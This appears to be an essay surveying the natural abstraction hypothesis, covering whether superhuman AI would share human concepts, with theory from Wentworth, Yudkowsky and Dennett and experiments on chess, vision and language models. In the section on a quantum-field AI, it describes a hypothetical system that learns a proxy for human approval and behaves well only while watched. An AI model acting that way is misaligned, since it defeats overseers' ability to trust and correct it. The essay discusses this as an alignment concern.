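In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth describes two alternatives to natural abstractions. A system can reason at a lower level, which gives correct answers but takes far more computing, or it can use abstractions that don't fit the world, which leads to bad predictions. Wentworth holds that efficient, correct reasoning requires natural abstractions. A system that avoided them might need exponentially more computing, for instance to simulate everything at the quantum level, or exponentially more training data. Nearly all highly capable systems should therefore end up using them.

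Wentworth also claims that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, with no continuous range of equally good ones between them. A weak or specialised system may use only a few of them, but a very general one needs nearly all. Wentworth would count the hypothesis as refuted if capable, general systems with different goals kept settling on different abstractions.

Even if quantum simulation takes too much computation, a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily use human-scale summaries, because there are many possible descriptions between quantum fields and everyday objects. Wentworth's main argument is about which information about a system stays useful. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research update, gives the example of gas molecules bouncing around in a box. In ordinary air, a molecule collides about 7 billion times per second, and each collision magnifies an error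 in its direction at least a hundredfold. Even an error of one part in 10³⁰ would make the direction unpredictable after about 15 collisions, or two nanoseconds. Only quantities that collisions can't change stay useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This applies to a superintelligence too, since it can't measure the starting state perfectly either.

Wentworth generalizes this in his Telephone Theorem. In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and it usually comes out garbled. If each whisper lost a tenth of the message, only about half a percent would be left after 50 whispers. So only information that hardly changes at each step can travel a long way.

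### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one observer can be sure that another observer's concepts contain its own. The paper calls such a concept a natural latent. A latent is a variable used in a model to explain observations, such as the unknown bias of a die. It is natural if it meets two conditions.

1. Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, one part of the world gives no further information about another. If you know exactly how a die is weighted, the first 500 rolls don't help you predict the next 500.
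2. Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out the latent. Either set of 500 rolls gives nearly the same estimate of how the die is weighted.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. You can find the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no information about those in a distant chunk. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets only the second condition. You can find the colour from almost any patch of the frame, but the patches also share lighting and shape, so one patch still gives you information about the others once you know the colour.

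Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X and Y, and each has a latent that mediates between X and Y. If Alice's latent is also redundant, meaning she could work it out from X alone and also from Y alone, then Bob's latent must determine hers. This is because her latent is information that X and Y share, and Bob's latent accounts for everything they share. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers only if hers is redundant, because Bob could use X itself or Y itself as his latent, since either one trivially mediates.

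The theorem still applies when there are small errors. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also give a reason to expect bounded systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, so a system that can pass along only a little information has an incentive to represent it. This is the best theoretical support for step 5, but it has three important gaps.

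Natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee covers only things that both observers predict equally well. People already predict the pressure of a gas about as well as anyone needs to. But a superhuman system would presumably predict the course of a disease much better than doctors can, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that its concepts include the ones doctors use.

The theorem also leaves open how hard the translation is. The digits of RSA-2048 determine its two prime factors, but finding them with known methods would take far more computing than anyone has. A system's internal variables could likewise determine a human concept that nobody could feasibly compute from them.

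Finally, a natural latent needn't be at a human scale. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, enough to fix its temperature to within about a twentieth of a degree. A litre of air contains 10¹⁵ such cubes. In a draughty room, a system with good enough instruments could use temperature in the physicist's sense and still have a far more detailed picture than someone reading a wall thermometer.

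### Whether coarse-graining depends on the observer

In 2026, critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis objected that even the gas is a less objective example than it looks. To calculate a gas's entropy in classical physics, a physicist divides the possible positions and velocities of the molecules into cells and counts the cells. Classical physics doesn't determine the size of the cells, so the physicist has to choose it, and different choices give different entropies.

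This part of the objection is fairly weak. Making all the cells smaller adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of the gas, so the entropy differences that experiments measure stay the same. Energy, volume and the number of molecules don't depend on the cells.

The objection is stronger when it concerns which variables to track. The physicist Edwin Jaynes discussed such a case in 1992. Suppose a box has half a mole of one gas on the left of a partition and half a mole of a nearly identical gas on the right. Somebody who can't tell the gases apart removes the partition and sees nothing happen, but somebody with a membrane that lets only one of them through could extract up to about 1,700 joules of work from the mixing at room temperature. The two observers use different variables and assign different entropies, and neither has made a mistake.

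The best summary of the gas depends on both the gas and what an observer can measure and do. A better-equipped observer still uses temperature and pressure, but also needs a variable for how far the gases have mixed. This suggests that superhuman systems would add to our physical concepts more often than discard them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thinking would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a 2024 reply to Wentworth, in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he expected some noticeable overlap with human concepts among those that only predict the natural world, and said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap for concepts about actions and what objects allow one to do, such as a chair being something to sit on, which matters less to a system with no legs.

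Yudkowsky expects the largest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have nothing like the human feeling of effort, so it might sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. He still thinks a match is possible, because "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a similar concept.

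It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. One reply in the discussion lists "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another reply disputes the classification of "marriage": after a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say that two people were never married, while their friends say they were. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, which is why he worries about them most. Much of what people want concerns their own states, such as being happy or free of pain.

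The best answer to Yudkowsky in that discussion is that predicting people requires modeling what goes on inside them. A system can better predict what somebody will buy, say or vote for if it represents what that person values. It may even need to represent ideals that people fail to live up to, just as knowing the right answer to a sum helps in predicting students' mistakes. The commenter who makes this argument adds that it gives no reason to expect the system's own goals to resemble human values. This seems right, since a system can understand what people value without sharing those values.

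Wentworth's personal estimate in 2024 was that Yudkowsky had about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right about this disagreement. A single number is a poor summary of a view that varies so much by type of concept. One could be nearly certain that the concept of electrons will carry over and quite unsure about human values.

### An AI that models everything with quantum fields

Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, to show what alien concepts could look like. Its model includes all the particles that make up people, but the AI never reasons in terms of people. To answer a question, it predicts the result of each sound its speaker could make and picks the sound with the best result. It could pass an exam by simulating how the examiner's hand would mark each answer, without considering what the questions mean.

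Such an AI would seem to understand every instruction. But when it had to act with no person present to approve or object, it would rely on a stand-in for human approval that it had learned in terms of quantum fields. That stand-in might have matched people's reactions throughout training and still have little to do with what they would want in a new situation.

Everyone in the discussion accepts that nobody could build this AI. The list of amplitudes that describes a quantum state grows exponentially with the number of particles. It becomes impractically long after a few dozen, and a human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. A quantum computer could avoid writing out the list, but it would need an enormous number of parts, and it couldn't copy a particular person's exact state into itself, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

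This rules out an AI that uses no summaries, which step 4 had already excluded. It does much less to remove the worry, because a system could use summaries that are practical to compute but differ from ours. For example, an ordinary computer could run a system that predicts approval from tone of voice, facial muscles and typing speed, and has no variable for what people actually approve of. The system might do very well while people were watching, then fail in the same way as the quantum-field AI when they weren't.

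To rule this out, Wentworth needs the stronger claim that such intermediate summaries are also either computationally demanding or inaccurate. That is plausible for a system that has to predict people in a wide range of situations, since tone of voice is a poor guide to what somebody will do next year. It is less plausible for a system trained on only a narrow range.

### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) considered a more capable version of the same AI. In his thought experiment, which began as an objection from Robert Nozick, Martians can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They can work out days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of anyone as having beliefs or desires.

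Dennett argues that the Martians would still miss a real pattern in the world. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker, or countless other people, could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see that these are all ways of placing the same order.

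A prediction contest between a Martian and a human shows the difference in effort. Both hear Mrs Gardner learn by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but first has to calculate many other things, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

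Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human already treats that human as having beliefs and a wish to win. He concludes that any beings who communicate and make predictions must apply these concepts to themselves, even if they fail to apply them to us.

The Martians can make their predictions without noticing the pattern only because they have unlimited computing power. A physical system has limited computing power, so it has a strong practical reason to group the broker's possible movements together. That doesn't mean it must group them by belief and desire, since the category "anything that has the effect of an order for 500 shares" would be enough to predict the market.

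In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines a real pattern more exactly, as one that allows a description of the data shorter than a full list. He uses pictures of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong color. A full list takes 900 bits. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, it takes only a short description of the bars plus about 73 bits for the exceptions. If a quarter are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

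By this standard, several patterns can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and does more work to make fewer errors. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of them right. He adds that creatures with other senses or interests might readily notice patterns that we can't see.

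Beliefs and desires are real patterns that summarise human behaviour very compactly. A superhuman system that deals with people would probably find them. It might also have a more complicated account of human behaviour that makes fewer mistakes, and use beliefs and desires only for quick estimates.

### What else sets a system's scale

The scale at which a system describes the world depends on more than its total computing power. In an example Dennett borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are, because the two animals eat differently.

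*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game in which two agents differ only in their goals. Each can flip the colours of pixels on a 6 by 6 board, with the same view and memory limit. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the middle black and the rim white. The first therefore has a use for the category "top half", and the second for "rim". But a commenter points out that if both play on one board, each has to predict the other, so both sets of categories become useful to both players. This illustrates why an AI among people would learn human concepts it has no other use for.

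Sensors matter less for a capable system than they first appear to. An agent with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept "blue", but people learned to use radio waves without being able to see them. Some deafblind people have learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Still, a system can't work with finer detail than its instruments can detect. Wolfram suggests that even the concept "object" might matter little to a mind that mainly experienced flowing fluids.

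A system's concepts also depend on what it can control. A human body has a few hundred muscles. Wolfram notes that people learned to fly helicopters but couldn't fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the adjustments, because there were too many to make at once. A system that directly controlled a million valves or molecular tools would need concepts for their combined effects, and these concepts might have no everyday equivalent.

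How fast a brain works affects which durations matter to it. Human neurons take a few milliseconds to respond. Light from everything nearby arrives within that time, so a room seems to appear all at once. Wolfram imagines a brain a million times faster, which would register individual photons. Light takes about 20 nanoseconds to cross a six-metre room, long enough for such a brain to take several steps of thought. In one day, it would do as much thinking as a human brain does in 2,700 years. It would still need the concept of a day to predict sunrise or office hours, but a day would be an odd unit for planning its own work.

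### Memory and bandwidth

Human concepts also have to fit in working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once. Wolfram puts its size at five or seven chunks, where a chunk is anything familiar enough to treat as one item. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the figure is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Graeme Halford and colleagues found in 2005 that people could just about interpret graphs in which four variables interacted, but did no better than chance with five.

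People may therefore prefer explanations with few parts even where no such explanation exists. A commenter on *The Plan* gives the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C, though nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C. A molecular simulation can produce the number, but a diagram of the causes would have arrows everywhere, so textbooks don't include one. A system that could keep track of 400 interacting variables might have a concept that makes the answer obvious. Wolfram expects bigger brains to use more words and fewer nested phrases, with single terms for things we need a sentence to describe.

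People also act on very little information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each carries only about one bit. At that rate, 80 years of waking life come to roughly 2 gigabytes. Other neuroscientists object that the estimate leaves out the constant fine control of the body, so the figure is best read as a measure of deliberate choices.

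The low figure partly supports step 5. If what people deliberately do contains so little information, a system predicting it has good reason to work at the scale of words and choices rather than follow every muscle fibre.

But it also suggests that human language is shaped by how slowly people can exchange information. Wolfram argues that minds need words because the patterns of activity in one brain mean nothing to another, so people have to put a thought into a standard form before anyone else can use it. Copies of the same AI model wouldn't have this problem, since their internal states already have the same format. Over an ordinary connection of a billion bits per second, they could exchange information 100 million times as fast as two people talking. They might have little use for anything like our words except when talking to us.

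### Which human concepts would survive

The considerations above protect different concepts, and they protect the concepts better than the scales.

| Human concept | Why a superhuman system would probably have it | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Electron, planet, temperature | It predicts well for any observer with suitable instruments | Much finer readings, and extra variables alongside it |
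| Chair, door handle | People's behaviour depends on it | The system's own actions may call for other groupings |
| Day | The Earth's rotation and human timetables follow it | The system may plan its own work in far shorter units |
| Belief, desire | It predicts people with very little computing | A more accurate account may replace it for careful work |
| Marriage, company | People and laws use it | The system may use it only when dealing with people |
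| Easy to understand | The system has to predict what people will follow | It may have no such concept for its own thinking |
| Human values | They help to predict what people will do | Nothing here makes the system share them |

Yudkowsky's division between nature, actions and reflection explains most of this table, but it misses one vulnerable group: concepts that describe nature but are shaped by the limits of human memory. Doctors sort many diseases into a handful of types, and economists sort millions of businesses into a few dozen sectors, partly because nobody could work with thousands of overlapping categories. Where the types have wide gaps between them, like the pairs of villages along the road, a more capable system would probably keep them and add finer ones. Without such gaps, it would have little reason to draw the lines where we do.

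Of the reasons a system would have to keep human concepts, the need to deal with people covers the widest range, including many concepts that physics gives it no reason to keep. It is also the least secure reason, because it lasts only as long as people's actions affect the system's goals.

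## What trained systems show about the scale of their concepts

AI systems already outperform people at some tasks, so researchers can examine whether these systems' internal concepts still resemble ours. The main difficulty is that most of them learned from text people wrote or labels people chose. If a language model groups robins with sparrows, that may be because birds form a natural category, or because English speakers call both birds. The second explanation would hold however much computing power the model had, so such a resemblance is weak evidence that limits on computing push a system towards human concepts. Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves offer a better test because they don't learn from human examples, though a game is much simpler than the real world.

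### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that a simple formula can accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its trained network. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the same time as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Because the training did not reward AlphaZero for resembling people, this is the best experimental evidence that a capable system finds some human concepts by itself. It shows only that the information is present in the network, which may not use it as people do.

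In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

1. Represent a concept as a list of numbers, or vector, with one number for each unit in a layer of the network. Multiplying these numbers by the units' activity in a position and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.
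2. Take the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose in some position, and several lines that it rated as worse. Find the simplest vector that scores at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the others. (The inequality runs the other way for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid.)
3. Collect other positions where the same vector separates good play from bad, and use some of them to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually picks different moves. Keep the concept only if this student improves on positions it hasn't seen.
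4. Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduce the vector better than patterns from human games do.

The third step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

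The study had four players and no comparison group, so their improvement could partly reflect easier puzzles or a greater readiness to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They think, plausibly, that players this experienced are less likely than others to have improved merely by looking for strange moves.

One of the puzzles illustrates these concepts. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves it further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king so much that White can later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points for six by the usual count. The grandmaster called a related idea "not natural".

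Chess players already think about pawns, weak kings and sacrifices. AlphaZero combined these ideas in a situation where people would not, and Schut and colleagues suggest that people wouldn't because they learn early on which ideas belong in which positions. AlphaZero's concepts therefore seem to group positions differently from human ones, but at a scale that people already use.

Another measurement suggests a large overlap. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, then counted the independent directions in which the network's activity varied. In one late layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 percent. The number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

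The method was also more likely to find learnable concepts than strange ones, because it could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity, and it discarded any that a student network couldn't learn from examples. Chess has no parts smaller than a piece or a square, so AlphaZero could not have discovered that finer physical detail was useful. The study was therefore more likely to find concepts at human scales within chess, and it doesn't test whether a system would use concepts of molecules rather than objects.

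*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepMind's chess network that plays without searching. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be recovered from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or the human concepts may no longer be needed there, because those layers turn earlier results into a value for a move. The same network plays close to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so some of its strength seems to come from familiar patterns.

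### Coarse and fine categories in vision

Vision models let researchers compare several scales in one experiment. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least resembles the other two. To get a model's answer, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar internal representations and take the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match a given answer a third of the time.

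Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared models with people at three levels of abstraction. Some sets of pictures came from three broadly different categories, some came from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. The researchers collected judgements from 473 people, then measured how often each model agreed with the majority and, for comparison, how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

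| Pictures | Ordinary models | Models adjusted to fit human judgements | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Ordinary models did best at telling everyday categories apart, and many of them had learned from labels or captions that mark those same distinctions. They did worst on broad categories, where one classifier was barely better than guessing. A classifier can learn to tell a lizard from a leaf without the concept "animal", and this one placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

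Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one model to imitate human judgements, used it to label many new sets of pictures, and trained other models on those labels. On broad categories, the retrained models agreed with the majority of people more often than a typical person did, which is possible because a majority averages out individual quirks. In 32 of 40 comparisons, they were also better than before at recognising a new category from one example.

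This gives some support to step 5, since human groupings helped with tasks other than imitating people. But people had also chosen the categories in most of those tasks, including breeds of pet and species of flower. The training task is enough to explain the results for ordinary models, so those results don't favour human scales or finer ones. Greater general ability didn't remove the gap either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025 and trained on text as well as images, did about as well as the better ordinary vision models, or slightly better.

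### How language models group words

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, with human judgments from psychology experiments in the 1970s. People had judged how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" or "chair", fitted into 34 categories, such as "bird" or "furniture".

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Shani and colleagues grouped similar embeddings together, making as many groups as people had used. They scored the match with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. The models' best layers scored about 0.55 on average.

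Size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older and give each word one fixed embedding, came close to the best scores of modern models. Shani and colleagues also tracked a seven-billion-parameter model through training. Its agreement with human categories rose quickly at first, then slowly, and showed no sign of falling with further training.

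The models were much worse at typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a model's embeddings could reflect this by placing "robin" closer than "penguin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Shani and colleagues then used a version of rate-distortion theory to ask which groupings are more efficient. They scored each grouping by

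bits that the group reveals about the item + β × average squared distance from the group's centre,

where a lower score is better and β, which they set to 1, is the weight on errors. If eight items form two groups of four, learning the group reveals one bit. The models' groupings always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

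The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. The formula measures distances between embeddings, and the method that produced the models' groups works by making those distances small. Human categories would do worse on such a test even if they were excellent summaries of the world. Models with better scores also didn't tend to do better on a broad test of knowledge.

The agreement on categories in this study doesn't show whether the models' concepts are as coarse as human ones or finer. The items were English words, the models had learned from human writing, and the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance. The study therefore couldn't detect whether a model would do better with 3,000 categories than with 34.

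### Whether different models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this to people by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of the same underlying reality. If that is right, the representations in better models should also become more like those in brains. The hypothesis is closely related to natural abstraction, but models could converge with one another without converging on human concepts.

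One of the main measures uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to it, and the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten chosen pictures, the overlap is 30 percent. With 1,001 pictures, chance alone would give 1 percent on average. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once.

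*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to reality. Wider networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises the similarity score CKA even when the lists are unrelated. If each list has as many numbers as there are items, two sets of random numbers score about 0.5. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs of layers, while two with 80 layers each offer 6,400, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance.

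To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared. The models' nearest neighbours still overlapped, but the distances to those neighbours differed between models.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that this correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). Comparing models at the middle or last layer instead preserved the trend's original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether larger models converge on the same overall structure.

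The dispute over how finely models agree matters more for step 5. A. Sophia Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapses when researchers use many more pictures, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that adding pictures also makes the test finer. Ten neighbours among 1,000 pictures are the closest 1 percent, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01 percent. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stays nearly stable. Both accounts fit models that agree on which pictures are broadly similar but disagree on the closest matches.

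*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models converge on relations between items rather than on distances. Part of the evidence comes from minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier test of nearest neighbours.

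Even real convergence could come from something other than the structure of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on different kinds of word pairs. Words on related topics clustered reliably in three models, but synonyms that looked different clustered reliably in only one. This suggests the models often learned which words appear together, a pattern that depends on what people write about.

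*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and attributed much of the similarity between models to their shared design. Untrained networks of similar design may agree simply because they have done little to their inputs, and width inflates CKA, so the comparison is weaker evidence against learned similarity than it looks. It does show, however, that a high CKA alone does not establish that two models have learned the same thing.

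None of this is evidence for human scales over finer ones, because the test items are mostly photographs people took and sentences people wrote, which already reflect what people notice.

### Finer features from a larger dictionary

Researchers often inspect a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns and represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few of them. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something a person can name. Researchers choose how many features the dictionary can hold.

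Larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for question marks, full stops and commas. It also cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same information as the old features, but with fewer active at a time.

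The network stays the same throughout and only the tool for inspecting it gets bigger, so this is not evidence that AI systems develop finer concepts as they grow.

Splitting happens partly because the tool's training penalises it for using many features at once. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) illustrates this with two properties, A and B. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or three features that never occur together: "only A", "only B" and "both". If each property is independently present half the time, the first dictionary uses one feature on average and the second uses 0.75. The penalty therefore favours the second, even though A and B are unrelated.

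Counting the bits needed to record every feature gives a more sensible answer. In this example, recording each feature separately takes 2 bits with the first dictionary and about 2.4 with the second, so splitting is wasteful. If A and B always occur together, the first dictionary still takes 2 bits but the second takes only 1, so a feature for "both" is worth having.

Broad features can also remain but miss some of the cases they should cover. A feature for punctuation might stop responding to commas once the dictionary has a separate feature for them. Researchers call this absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising as dictionaries get larger and use fewer features at a time. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which a dictionary reliably recovers a feature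 if switching it off doesn't restrict the values the others can take. "Punctuation" doesn't meet this condition, because when it is off, "comma" must be off too.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether features keep splitting into finer ones as the dictionary grows. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned three small logical tasks, which limited the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a suitable penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising, even though there were no more meaningful features to find.

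Feature splitting therefore doesn't show whether a network's concepts are at human scales or finer ones. A network that contains information about both commas and punctuation can use either, and we can't tell which it uses from the dictionary alone. To find out whether larger networks have finer concepts, researchers would have to inspect networks of different sizes with the same tool and settings, then change the features they find and see how each network's behaviour changes.

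### Better language models and human reading

Reading times are the clearest case of more capable models becoming less like people. Readers spend longer on words they don't expect. For a language model, a word's unexpectedness is measured by its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers measure how much a model's surprisals improve a statistical prediction of how long people spend on each word.

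Among earlier language models, those that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested larger models, using five GPT-Neo and eight OPT language models and two sets of reading times. The models that predicted text better were worse at predicting how long people took to read it. The larger models especially underestimated the time people spend on names, probably because they had memorised many of the sequences in which the names appear.

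Larger models usually also learn from more text, so *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) varied model size and the amount of training separately. Most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, and their predictions then got worse. This was mainly due to the amount of training text, although very small models never became good enough to predict reading times well. Somebody who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in fewer than 900 million in 80 years, whereas the seven-billion-parameter model that Shani and colleagues followed had learned from about 2.5 trillion tokens.

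*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also supports this. It finds that the models that best predict reading times behave like n-gram models, which predict the next word from only the last few. It also cites evidence that as language models improve, simple word frequencies add more to their predictions of reading times. Readers seem to rely on rougher statistics than a powerful model does.

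This favours finer detail, because the larger models make distinctions among names and phrases that most readers can't. But the models could have different expectations from people without having different concepts. Someone who knows a poem by heart finds none of its words surprising, yet understands them as a first-time reader does. The models may likewise have the same concepts as people and a much better memory. That would still be evidence that superhuman systems wouldn't keep to human levels of detail, but not that they would abandon our categories.

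### How much capacity the experiments cover

The largest model that Shani and colleagues tested had 240 times as many parameters as the smallest. A kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle compute about 10²⁵ times as fast as a human brain. Even if every experiment agreed, a trend over a factor of 240 would be a poor guide to what happens over a factor of 10²⁵. These studies also leave out some of the strongest systems, because outside researchers can't usually inspect the internal activity of models such as Claude or GPT.

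A better test would train systems of very different sizes on physical measurements, without human text or labels, and inspect them all with the same tool. If the larger systems subdivided the smaller ones' categories, human concepts could remain as the coarse levels of a finer scheme. If they drew new boundaries instead, step 5 would be harder to defend. AI weather models come closest, since they learn from records of the atmosphere, but people chose the variables and grid spacing before training.
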